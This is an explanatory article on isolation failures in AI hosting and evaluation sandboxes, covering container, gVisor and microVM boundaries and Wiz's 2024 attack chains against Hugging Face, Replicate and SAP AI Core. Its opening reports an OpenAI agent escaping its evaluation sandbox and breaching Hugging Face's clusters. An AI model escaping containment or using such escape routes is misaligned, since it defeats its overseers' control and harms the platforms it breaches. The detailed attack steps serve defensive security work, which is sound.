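# Isolation failures in AI model evaluation and hosting sandboxes

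## How AI platforms separate untrusted code from shared systems

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. AI hosting platforms depend on sandboxes to run models, datasets and applications that strangers upload. Model developers depend on them to test models as agents, which run commands on a real computer and act on the results. Some of these tests involve breaking into computer systems. In both cases, the company runs code that nobody there has read, on machines and networks that it also uses for other customers and for itself.

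In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, and over a weekend it reached several of the company's internal clusters (groups of machines managed as one). The agent was OpenAI's and had first broken out of OpenAI's own sandbox, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. When a sandbox fails, how far an intruder gets depends largely on which systems the sandbox shares with other work and which passwords and tokens it contains.

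### Where the untrusted code comes from

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, but some file formats used to save models also hold instructions that run when the file is loaded. Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so loading a pickle file amounts to running a program written by the file's author.

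Datasets can also expose a platform to untrusted code, though they look even safer because they consist of text, images or tables. To preview or convert a dataset, a platform needs a dataset loader, which is software that reads the dataset's files and configuration and turns them into rows. Some loaders run a script that comes with the dataset, and some evaluate parts of the configuration as a template. The July 2026 intruder used one path of each kind, and Hugging Face has since closed both.

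Hosted applications and agents both clearly require the platform to run untrusted code. An application is a program that the customer expects the platform to run. An agent under test receives a shell, the command line through which a user controls a computer, because the test measures what the agent can do with one. The evaluator cannot review the code beforehand, since the model writes it during the test, and forbidding most commands would spoil the measurement. Containing the code therefore depends on the environment around the job.

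### One job and its boundaries

When a platform receives a dataset and starts a program to read it, the program runs as a process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory. For nearly everything else, such as opening a file or sending data, the process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. An ordinary process still shares the machine's files, network connection and list of running programs with every other process there.

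A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of its host machine and shares the machine's kernel with processes outside the group. Linux has no single container feature, so container software combines several. Namespaces give the group its own process list, user accounts and network interfaces, control groups cap its processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp blocks chosen system calls. In *Firecracker*, a paper from Amazon's cloud business, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) regard the filter as the most important of these for security.

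Most large platforms manage containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs them across many machines. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together and share a network address. According to *Multi-tenancy*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, all pods in a cluster can by default communicate with each other, unencrypted, and look up the names of services anywhere in the cluster. Operators can write network policies that forbid this, but Kubernetes ignores those policies unless the cluster has a network plug-in that supports them.

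The next boundary is the node, the physical or virtual machine that runs the pods. Hardware or virtualisation separates one node from another. Pods on the same node share its kernel, its network interface and the kubelet, the program the cluster uses to start and stop pods there. Google Cloud describes a node as having a superset of its pods' privileges, so an attacker gains much more by compromising the node than by compromising any one pod. A privileged pod is barely separated from its node because it has nearly the same powers as the machine. Operators normally reserve that setting for their own maintenance software.

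Nodes together form the cluster. Access rules determine who can read or change what through the cluster's management interface, and they usually apply to a named section of the cluster called a namespace. Every tenant (a customer whose work runs on systems shared with others) depends on that interface and the database behind it. Anyone who can write to the database has full control of the cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*. Data can also leak between tenants through storage, because a storage volume belongs to the whole cluster and outlives the pod that used it. Kubernetes maintainers advise operators who share storage classes to have the cluster delete volumes after use. Nodes fetch container images, the packaged files that containers start from, from an image registry. A tenant who can read a shared registry can read other tenants' software, and one who can write to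 it can change what they run.

The cluster runs inside a cloud account, often alongside other clusters and services. The provider's permission system controls which identities can access which databases, storage and machines in the account. Nodes need some of these permissions to function. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), every node in a managed cluster receives permission by default to start itself up and assign network addresses to pods, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata*.

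The last boundary separates these systems from the internet. Firewalls enforce it by restricting egress, the network traffic leaving an environment. Evaluators often block internet access entirely, but an agent doing software work needs public software packages, so they install a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages for machines without internet access. The mirror has to accept requests from the sandbox and send requests to the internet, so it is connected to both sides of the boundary. Willison reported that OpenAI's agent found a previously unknown flaw in one such server, JFrog's Artifactory.

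Lateral movement is the use of access to one system to gain access to others. An intruder can move from one pod to another, or through a node into the rest of the cluster. Giving each tenant its own nodes only partly prevents this, because tenants still share the management interface, and an intruder on one node can use the permissions of its kubelet or other pods to reach tenants elsewhere.

### What an attacker must break in a container, gVisor and a microVM

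An attacker can break out of a container and into its node with one working flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that sets up the container. Filtering system calls reduces the number of places where a kernel flaw could lie, but a platform for arbitrary code cannot filter very much. Agache and colleagues cite measurements that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needs 224. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative from Google, describe the contained program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a product to promote, but the description is fair for any system call that passes the filter and reaches a flaw.

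gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This user-space kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program on the machine, and from inside the sandbox it looks like Linux. When the untrusted code asks for its process number, for instance, the Sentry answers from its own table and the real kernel never hears of the request. Other requests do require help from the real kernel, and for those the Sentry makes its own calls from a short permitted list, without passing the untrusted code's call through. In the usual configuration it cannot create new network sockets on the machine. An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the Linux kernel that the short list still exposes. The two kernels share no code, and the Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. The price is compatibility: programs cannot use any kernel feature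 that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which runs one untrusted workload. Here the designers let the untrusted code attack the inner kernel as much as it likes and assume that it may win. What it must break to reach the machine is the virtualisation layer, which consists of hardware support, a part of the Linux kernel called KVM, and a program called the monitor that imitates disks and network cards. Firecracker, the monitor that AWS built for its service Lambda, has about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the general-purpose monitor that it replaced in the design. Agache and colleagues also wrap Firecracker in a restrictive sandbox of its own, the jailer, which permits 24 system calls, each with further checks. An attacker who takes over the monitor then needs another flaw to get out of the jailer.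 (A flaw in KVM would skip that step, since KVM is already part of the machine's kernel.)

Sources agree that containers are the weakest of these. Google Cloud counts a container as one layer of security and wants two, and AWS's *Tenant Isolation* recommends a microVM or user-space kernel with strict network policies for tenants who run untrusted code. Ranking gVisor against microVMs is harder. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard in one document, but in gVisor's *Security Model* they argue that a virtual machine's safety depends on how much complicated device code the host exposes to it. The second statement seems more useful, and it also favors Firecracker, whose designers removed most of that device code for the same reason. Neither gVisor's developers nor Firecracker's offer a failure rate. Agache and colleagues concede that isolation, unlike speed or memory use,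 remained "stubbornly qualitative" as a design goal.

Some attacks bypass all of these designs. Code in any sandbox may be able to infer data from the timing and other side effects of a shared processor, and preventing this requires fixes in the hardware or the host. More commonly, the sandbox has legitimate access to something valuable, so an intruder who can reach a weak service over the network or finds a password in a file does not need to escape the sandbox.

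### How a pod gets its identity and secrets

The simplest way to give a program a secret is through an environment variable, a named value that the platform sets when the program starts. Database passwords and access tokens for other services are often passed this way. Any code running in the process can read them, and an intruder can sometimes read them without running code. According to the company's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the first flaw only returned the contents of local files, but those included the pod's environment, with its secrets and tokens.

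Kubernetes also gives each pod a service account, the identity the pod uses to access the cluster's management interface. By default, it places a token for that account inside the pod, even if the pod doesn't need it. The default account can do very little, but the risk increases if an operator grants it more permissions or assigns the pod a more powerful account. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, tokens were long-lived and static before version 1.22; since then, they have expired within minutes or hours, and the cluster renews them automatically. The management interface checks a token's signature and expiry, and whether its pod still exists. An outside system that checks only the signature and expiry will keep accepting a deleted pod's token until it expires. Kubernetes' *Application Security Checklist* therefore includes turning off the automatic token for pods that never use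 the interface.

The cloud provider's instance metadata service is another source of credentials. It is an address inside a cloud machine that gives software on the machine its details and temporary credentials. Those credentials carry the node role, which is the set of cloud permissions belonging to the machine rather than to one pod on it. Developers therefore don't need to store permanent passwords on machines, and AWS replaces the credentials before they expire, as AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes. Replacing them does little against an intruder who is still inside, because the intruder can request the new ones.

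Pods on the machine can also query the metadata service, which answers them by default. Kubernetes maintainers warn that the service may hold the credentials the kubelet uses to join the cluster, as well as cloud credentials. AWS acknowledges that, unless access is restricted, a pod's containers can obtain the node role and perhaps the roles of other pods on the node. Even a program that runs no untrusted code can leak the credentials if an outsider can choose the addresses it fetches. This is called server-side request forgery, which means making a server send a network request that the requester could not send directly. Operators can block pods' access to the metadata service's address.

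A node role can give access to the cluster as well as the cloud account. In AWS's managed Kubernetes service, the sample default configuration in AWS's *Identity and Access Management* maps the role to the cluster's group for nodes, so one credential identifies its holder to both systems. An intruder who escapes onto the node may also find other credentials, because storage drivers and network plug-ins run a pod on every node, each with its own token. Some storage drivers can modify the cluster's record of every node, because the access rules cannot limit that permission to the local node's record. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* advises operators to treat the permissions of all such software as available from any node.

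### The arithmetic of layers

Security engineers stack boundaries in the hope that an intruder who passes one will stop at the next. How much this helps depends on whether the boundaries fail independently. For any three, the chance that all of them fail is

P(first) × P(second, given that the first failed) × P(third, given that both failed).

Suppose a system has three boundaries, the dataset loader, the cluster and the cloud account, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if the loader's pod holds a credential that opens both the cluster and the cloud account, the other two boundaries fail whenever the loader does. All three then fail once in 100 attempts, which is 10,000 times as often, although a diagram of the system would still show three boundaries.

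If an operator removes the credential from nine pods in ten, and an attack is equally likely to land on any pod, the combined probability becomes 1/100 × (1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10,000), or about once in 1,000. This is ten times lower than before, but still a thousand times higher than independence would give. To come within a factor of two of once in a million, the operator could leave the credential in no more than about one pod in 10,000.

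These figures are illustrative, and "once in 100 attempts" somewhat overstates how secure software is. An intruder without a working flaw fails every time, and one who has found a flaw can usually exploit it repeatedly until somebody repairs it. The 1/100 is probably better read as the chance that a given intruder has a working flaw for that boundary. Boundaries are then independent if a flaw in one doesn't help an intruder get through the next. Two containers nested on the same kernel are not independent, because one kernel flaw can defeat both. gVisor and the Linux kernel come closer because they share no code. But if the pod inside gVisor can still fetch the node role's credentials from the metadata service, the intruder can log in to the cloud account without attacking either kernel.

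## Hugging Face in 2024: an uploaded model and an application build

In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded a model to Hugging Face and used it to obtain the identity of a machine in one of the platform's clusters. They got the identity through the metadata service, without attacking the kernel. In a separate attack, they used the build step of a hosted application to reach an image registry that also served other customers. Wiz published both attacks in April of that year, alongside a reply from Hugging Face.

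### Why loading a pickle file runs code

Wiz's model was a pickle file. The format is popular because it can save almost any Python object, including objects that a program cannot rebuild just by copying bytes. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an object that stores only the name of a file of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. To restore the object, Python has to call a function that opens the file and reads the weights.

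Pickle does this with a small interpreter inside Python that runs the saved file one instruction at a time. Most instructions only place a number, a piece of text or a list on a stack of intermediate results. Others import a function by name from any library on the loading machine, or call an imported function with arguments from the file. When the instructions run out, the object on top of the stack is the model. The interpreter cannot distinguish a function that reads weights from one that deletes files, and will call either.

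A pickle file stores functions only by name, so it can use only functions that the loading machine already has. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that this restriction gives little protection, because some of Python's built-in functions can run any text as code.

### From the model to the cluster

Hugging Face knew about the danger and scanned for it. Its scanner lists the functions a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights suspicious names on the model's page. The company warns that this is "not 100% foolproof", but even a perfect scanner would not have stopped Wiz, because at the time Hugging Face would run a customer's pickle model on its own machines even after flagging it as dangerous. It did this because so many users still depended on the format. The warning could help people decide whether to download the file, but it did not protect the platform.

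Hugging Face's Inference API lets people try a model from its web page without installing anything. Wiz's researchers altered a copy of a legitimate model, uploaded it as a private model and requested a prediction. When the Inference API loaded the file, they gained control of a pod in a cluster on AWS's managed Kubernetes service.

From that pod, the researchers could query the node's metadata service and get the credentials of the node role. The cluster treated any caller with this role as one of its nodes, so they could use the credentials to obtain a cluster token. This required a detail about the cluster that they could not guess, but the role's default permissions let them look it up. As a node, they could list the cluster's pods and read the secrets belonging to their own pod. Wiz concluded that these secrets made lateral movement within the cluster possible.

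The steps Wiz describes were requests that services accepted, so gVisor or a microVM would probably not have stopped them, even though Wiz's introduction mentions "container escape techniques".

Wiz calls this configuration a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default. Its researchers had seen it often enough to build a public hacking exercise around it before they tested Hugging Face. They recommended using the newer version of the metadata service with a hop limit, which can keep the service's responses from reaching pods. That would have prevented the attacker from obtaining the node role, but the attacker would still have been able to run code in a pod and use whatever secrets and network access it had.

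### Why the build needed its own defences

Hugging Face's service for hosting applications is called Spaces. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, which lists the commands for building a container image and names the program to start when the container runs. Wiz's researchers first put their code in that program. It ran in an environment they described as "quite restrictive and isolated", and they reported no way out of it.

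The researchers then moved the code into the build commands, which Hugging Face ran in a different environment. That environment was connected to an internal image registry, where the build system stored the pieces of each image. The registry also served other customers and did not limit the researchers to their own images, so they could download or overwrite any image in it.

The customer writes the commands in both phases, so both run untrusted code, but they need different access. A running application has to answer its visitors, and the operator can deny it write access to every shared system. A build has to fetch software packages and save an image to a location from which other machines will later start it. An operator who writes a threat model (an account of what an attacker could do from a given position, and to whom) only for the running application will therefore miss the most valuable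 thing a build can reach. The mistake is easy to make because employees write the build commands at an ordinary software company, so the build system can treat those commands as trusted.

Damage done during a build can also outlast it. If an attacker overwrites another owner's image, the hostile code runs the next time that owner's application starts from it, possibly with access to the owner's secrets. Strictly confining running applications does little to protect the owner, because the hostile code runs as the application itself. This is a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already rely on.

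Wiz recommended that operators require authentication even for internal registries and limit access to them. Limiting access matters more here because a build has to log in to save its own image. If that login opened the whole registry, the researchers would have had the same access as before. The registry has to restrict each build's credential to one customer's images.

### What Wiz showed about other customers' data

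Wiz demonstrated that it could run code in both services, take on a node's identity and read secrets in the cluster. Wiz's reports differ on how far it got into other customers' work. The April post says that Wiz "could gain" access to other customers' models, and that a malicious actor could have used the secrets to do serious harm. A later entry in Wiz's database of cloud incidents says more definitely that the researchers were able to move laterally and "achieve cross-tenant access" to models, applications and datasets.

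Statements to the press were closer to the stronger version. Wiz's head of research and its chief technology officer told The Information that they had been able to access and edit private models. In August 2024, two of the researchers presented the work at the Black Hat security conference, along with tests of Replicate and SAP. At the time, TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) described access to confidential data and models across the platforms.

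The accounts are consistent if "access" means that the researchers held credentials that would have opened the models. In their April post, they do not report opening, copying or changing any particular customer's model, or replacing another customer's image in the registry. The incident entry describes a supply chain attack through such a replacement as theoretical. The researchers inferred the harm from the credentials they had obtained. That inference is fairly safe, because a hostile intruder with the same credentials would have had no reason to stop there.

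The April post also included a broader warning, which SC Media repeated, that attackers might reach millions of private models and applications. That figure covers all AI hosting providers combined, and the researchers did not establish how many of those models and applications the Hugging Face secrets would have exposed. Neither company said whether anyone else had used either route before Wiz did.

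### Hugging Face's reply and its case for pickle

Hugging Face said it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit". It did not list the fixes, but said it had significantly segmented and strengthened the areas where models run. It had also begun using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check its cloud configuration, so both companies had a commercial interest in a good outcome. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in August that Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP had all fixed the flaws Wiz disclosed.

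Hugging Face saw three options for pickle, which were to ban it, do nothing, or allow it and reduce the risk. It chose to allow it "for now", mainly because people still used it heavily, often for tests or other low-risk work where familiarity mattered more than safety. It had already written documentation, built scanners, labelled suspicious files and developed a safer format, and it complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little. Dropping pickle was "not out of the question", and the same post included a warning from Nicolas Patry, who created the safer format, that support might end in the near future.

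This is a reasonable case for letting people exchange pickle files, but a weaker one for loading flagged files on shared machines, because Hugging Face could have stored and distributed them without offering to run them. Figures from 2026 give some idea of how many files a stricter policy would have excluded. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle-based files in popular new repositories. The scanner had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. Refusing only the files labelled unsafe would have excluded very few, but would have let through any threats the scanner missed. Refusing every file without a safe label would have excluded about a third.

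### Pickle and safetensors in 2026

The safer format is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the blocks of numbers following it. The file contains no instructions, so a loader has nothing to execute. The security company Trail of Bits audited the software, and the results allowed safetensors to become the default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

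Safetensors has since become the default on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) also describes work to bring the format into the core of PyTorch, the software library that did most to spread pickle. Version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models, removed the option to save in the less safe formats. The company introduced that version in *Transformers v5* (2025).

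Hugging Face still accepts pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, and 21% offered nothing else. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories. The figures are not directly comparable because the second sample contains only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the first includes older ones. New models seem to use pickle much less, but the old files remain available. Model authors who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it.

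PyTorch has also made loading safer. Since version 2.6, its loader has by default used a restricted interpreter that calls only functions on an approved list, according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*. Some legitimate models need other functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn off the restriction so their models will load, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

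Hugging Face now shows results from more scanners than it did in 2024, including JFrog's and, through a partnership that VirusTotal (2025) described, VirusTotal's. These scanners still miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that its researchers uploaded a malicious test file that the platform's scanners missed. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face helped to develop, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They trace many such errors to scanners that judge a file by the names of the functions it imports, because harmless models and attacks can use the same function. Their own scanner, which examines how the file uses each function, detected all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, they assembled the test set themselves, and attackers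 have not yet had much time to adapt.

Replacing pickle removes only the danger in the weights file, because a model repository can also contain code and configuration. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that another Hugging Face library loaded saved models unsafely, a flaw since fixed.

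Attackers have also begun to use GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers that, like safetensors, holds data rather than instructions. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform and found five malicious GGUF models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a malicious Windows program in the model file and later altered the file so that the model would print a command for unpacking it. Loading the file does not start the hidden program, so the attack depends on a person, or an agent with a shell, running the command.

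## Replicate and SAP AI Core in 2024: customer containers on shared networks

Replicate, which hosts AI models, and SAP AI Core, a service from the business software company SAP for training and running them, let customers run their own containers. An attacker could therefore run code on either platform without exploiting anything, whereas on Hugging Face's Inference API the code had to be hidden in a model file. This made the network around the container the first boundary that mattered. Wiz got past it on both platforms and described how in two 2024 reports, *The risk in malicious AI models* (May) and *SAPwned* (July).

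### A trusted program in the customer's pod

Replicate's customers package their models with Cog, an open-source tool that puts a model, the libraries it needs and a small web server into a container image. Wiz uploaded an image containing its own code and requested a prediction, which ran the code as root, the administrator account, within the container. But the pod was not privileged and had no service account, so the researchers had no easy way onto the node and could not use the cluster's management interface.

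They did notice an open network connection belonging to a program they could not see. Containers in the same pod can have separate files and process lists, but they share a network namespace, including its interfaces and connections. NCC Group's *A Survey of Istio's Network Security Features* describes this as part of how Kubernetes builds a pod. Sharing the namespace lets a helper program communicate with the main one as if both were on the same machine. It also lets an intruder in one container attack the other's traffic, which development teams often don't realise, according to Wiz.

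At Replicate, the other program was called the director. Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke wrote in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that a model takes its instructions from the director, and that only the director is trusted to communicate with the rest of Replicate. This is a sensible way to keep secrets out of customers' code, and it partly worked, since the researchers looked for the director's password in their own container and did not find it.

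The director's traffic, however, went through the network interface it shared with the model. Linux divides root's powers into separate permissions called capabilities, and the model's container had two that let a program read and forge network traffic. The director's traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could see that it went to Redis, an in-memory database. Redis required a password only at login, and the director had already logged in. The researchers inserted their own commands into its connection, and the server carried them out as if the director had sent them.

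Stronger isolation around the whole pod, such as a microVM, would probably not have prevented this, because the model and the director would both have been inside it.

### What an attacker could have done with the queue

Replicate used the Redis server as a task queue, a list of jobs waiting to be run. Each entry identified a model and contained the customer's input, some details about the customer, and an address for updates on the prediction. Entries from many customers shared the same queue.

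To avoid touching anyone else's data, Wiz changed a request from a second account it owned. Its server then received the prediction's input and output, and the researchers showed that they could alter the output. An attacker with access to the queue could have read whatever customers typed into models, including personal information, and changed the answers their applications received. Changing the answers is worse than reading the data if an application acts on them without a person checking.

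Wiz adds that an attacker could have queried customers' private models. The queue held requests and results, not the weights needed to copy a model, but someone who sends enough queries may still learn a good deal about the model and its training data.

The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) repeated Wiz's broadest claim, that the flaw would have exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on one request, but they had also established that the queue served multiple customers. The claim is therefore well supported for many customers, and it holds for all of them if Replicate had no other queue.

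### Replicate's repair

According to Nickstenning and colleagues, the attack required the model to have privileged access to the shared network namespace and the director's traffic to be unencrypted. Replicate already knew about the unencrypted traffic and had planned to encrypt its internal traffic. It postponed that work because it thought the network isolation of its containers made encryption less urgent, but it had missed that the model and the director shared a namespace.

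Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. On 2 February, just over two weeks later and less than 24 hours after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the two capabilities from every model container, which was enough to stop the attack. Since 20 February it has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. Replicate investigated and found no evidence that anyone besides Wiz knew of the flaw or had used it.

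Neither change gives the model a network of its own. Before trying the director's connection, the researchers had opened a new one to the Redis server from their own container, and only the password stopped them. Kubernetes applies network policies to whole pods, so a policy cannot let the director reach the queue while blocking the model in the same pod. The password therefore still mattered. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how Wiz researchers later returned to Replicate, escaped from a container onto its node, found the password there and reached the same central queue.

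### Network rules that a pod could avoid

SAP AI Core connects to its customers' databases and cloud storage, so it holds the access keys they provide. Wiz tested whether one customer could get another's keys. A customer describes a job in a workflow file and the platform creates a pod from that file, so the customer chooses some of the pod's settings as well as the code it runs.

SAP restricted the pod's network access with Istio, an open-source service mesh (software that manages traffic between a cluster's services). Istio puts a proxy called a sidecar into each pod and redirects the pod's traffic through it. At first the researchers could reach almost nothing on the network. They then requested pod settings that would give them more privileges, but SAP's admission control rejected the obviously dangerous ones, such as running as root.

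SAP allowed two other settings. One lets the containers in a pod see each other's processes. The researchers used it to read the sidecar's configuration, including a token for Istio's central server. The other sets the numeric user ID a container runs under. SAP had forbidden root's ID but not the one Istio reserves for its proxy. The redirection rules use this ID to recognise and exempt the proxy's own traffic, which they would otherwise send straight back to the proxy. Code running under the same ID was also exempt and could reach the internal network without restriction.

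Istio's maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability. Pulse Security's *Istio egress bypass* reported the same weakness to them in August 2023, five months before Wiz first wrote to SAP, and they replied that it was "working as expected and documented". Istio's *Security Best Practices* says there is "minimal security boundary" between an application and its sidecar, and that operators should treat the sidecar's control of outgoing traffic as best-effort. Its *Security Model* tells them to assume that anyone who compromises an application has also compromised its sidecar. Its *Application Requirements* asks developers not to run applications under the reserved ID, but an attacker can ignore that unless admission control enforces it.

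SAP had, in effect, used a traffic manager as a firewall. *Best Practices for Secure Istio Deployment with Gloo Mesh Core* reaches the same conclusion. Its publisher, Solo.io, sells products built on Istio and so has an interest in clearing Istio of blame, but Istio's own documentation supports the conclusion. The mistake was still easy to make, because Istio has a setting that appears to block connections to any service the operator has not listed. The professional tester who wrote Pulse Security's advisory could not tell from the documentation whether bypassing that setting counted as a vulnerability. In Istio's newer ambient mode, the proxy runs in a separate pod on the node, where a compromised application does not control it.

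### From the network to control of the cluster

Once the researchers could reach the internal network, very little stopped them from going further. The table lists their steps in the order Wiz reports them. SAP has not described its fixes in detail, so the last column gives the usual fix for each kind of flaw.

| Step | Assumption that failed | What the researchers gained | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
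| Run a pod under the proxy's user ID, with a shared process list | Admission control blocks every dangerous setting, and the sidecar handles all outgoing traffic | Unrestricted access to the internal network, and a token for reading Istio's configuration | Permit only approved user IDs and settings; enforce network rules outside the pod |
| Ask the logging service for its configuration | Only SAP's own staff and software will ask | AWS keys, and with them logs from SAP's services and customers' pods | Require a login, and keep keys out of the configuration |
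| Open six network file shares | Anything that can reach a share may use it | Customers' code and training datasets | Require credentials to open a share |
| Read from the deployment tool | Only administrators can reach it | Credentials to read and change SAP's internal container images and software packages | Remove the tool, or require a login |
| Install a package through the deployment tool | Anyone who can reach it may deploy software | Administrator rights over the cluster, and customers' cloud credentials | The same, and limit the tool's own permissions |

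The logging service was Loki, an open-source program. It used AWS keys to save its logs to a storage bucket, and it returned those keys to anyone who requested its configuration. SAP told Wiz that the logs from SAP's own services were not sensitive.

The file shares used AWS's Elastic File System. By default, anyone with network access to such a share can view and edit its files without credentials, as SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* also explains. The folders were arranged by customer ID, so an attacker could have picked out a customer and read or altered its training data.

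The most damaging weakness was in the deployment tool, Helm, which installs packaged software on a Kubernetes cluster. Helm's second version relied on a server inside the cluster called Tiller, which by default accepted requests without authentication. Tiller installed software using its own permissions, so the cluster checked Tiller's permissions and could not detect that the request came from a customer's pod. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The researchers had Tiller install a package that created a pod with administrator rights over the cluster.

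With those rights, an attacker could have entered other customers' pods, copied or changed their models and data, and read the keys they had stored with SAP. Wiz tested whether it could read stored keys on its own account and retrieved its keys for AWS, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, a public image registry, all in readable form. Because those keys work outside SAP AI Core, an attacker could also have reached customers' own cloud storage and databases. Wiz also found a key SAP uses to read and write its images in Google's container registry. With write access to that registry, an attacker could have carried out a supply chain attack like the one possible through Hugging Face's image registry.

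### SAP's repair and the companies' statements

Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first vulnerability on 16 February and replaced the relevant secrets. On 28 February, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed fixes for all the reported vulnerabilities on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz published its findings on 17 July. SecurityWeek counts five flaws in all.

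SAP had more to repair than Replicate, in more systems, so it is not surprising that its fixes took longer. The bypass is more worrying. Wiz doesn't say which flaws the bypass exploited, but the sequence is consistent with SAP having blocked one entry point while much of the system behind it was still exposed.

SAP confirmed that no customer data was compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Wiz says the same about both platforms. What they mean by "compromised" is less clear. In August 2024 one of the researchers told TechTarget that, across Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". The denials and this statement can both be true if data counts as compromised only when somebody hostile has it. The researchers listed files in other customers' folders at SAP, but they report altering only their own request at Replicate.

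In the same interview, Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, concluded instead that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. He may well be right, but these two cases are poor evidence for it, because neither required the researchers to break out of a container through the kernel.

### Whether an internal service needs authentication

Operators may leave internal services without logins because they would otherwise have to create, distribute, replace and protect credentials, and a mistake can take the service down. Several of the programs at SAP also came without authentication. Helm's version 2 documentation says that the default installation "applies no security configurations" and calls it appropriate for a cluster in a private network with no other users. Grafana's *Manage authentication* states that Loki has no authentication layer of its own.

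Both sets of instructions come with conditions, though. Helm's *Quickstart Guide* says that anyone using a shared cluster, including a production cluster, must take extra steps to secure the installation. Grafana requires operators to put a proxy that checks logins in front of Loki. The defaults are reasonable on a network where a company's employees wrote or chose everything that runs, but SAP AI Core routinely put customers' code on the network. By 2024 it was also relying on Tiller, which Helm's developers no longer supported. Datadog's *Tiller is deployed* treats any installation of Tiller as a high-severity fault for that reason.

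Wiz argues that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident, and its account supports this. After the first step, everything of value that the researchers gained came directly or indirectly from a service that did not require authentication. If Loki, the file shares and Tiller had required it, the researchers would have had only a map of the network and a token for reading Istio's configuration. They might still have found another weakness, but they had no reason to keep looking once they controlled the cluster.

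SAP even had a suitable tool installed. Istio cannot reliably restrict what a hostile pod sends, but it can restrict what other pods accept, because an attacker who controls one pod's sidecar does not control the sidecar in front of Loki or Tiller. Istio's maintainers describe this as the actual security boundary. The operator has to turn it on: by default the proxies also accept unencrypted connections from clients that have not identified themselves. Requiring identification is not sufficient either, since a customer's pod may have a valid identity. The operator also needs rules about which identities may use which service. (The file shares were outside the cluster and would have needed AWS's own controls.)

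Replicate's queue required a password, but the password did not protect it, for two reasons. The connection was unencrypted, so the server accepted forged commands as the director's, and the director's login gave access to requests from many customers. Encryption fixed the first problem. The second called for a narrower login, as with Hugging Face's image registry. If each director had been able to access only the requests for its own model, an attacker who took over its connection would have reached only the model he had uploaded himself.

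SAP's storage bucket did require credentials, but Loki had them and exposed them. An operator who secures most services but leaves one open has to check what that one reveals about the others. This is tedious, which is probably one reason so many operators prefer to trust the network.

Weak isolation between customers was still a problem in 2026. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 32 clusters at 25 companies that rent out AI chips. They found storage servers that did not properly check who could open a volume, and clusters that did not block traffic between pods by default. In one cluster, the kubelet on every node was reachable from the public internet, though the operator presumably thought it was internal. The researchers used that cluster's faults to run code as a second tenant, which they also controlled. They do not say how many of the 25 companies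 had each fault, so the results do not show how common each one was.

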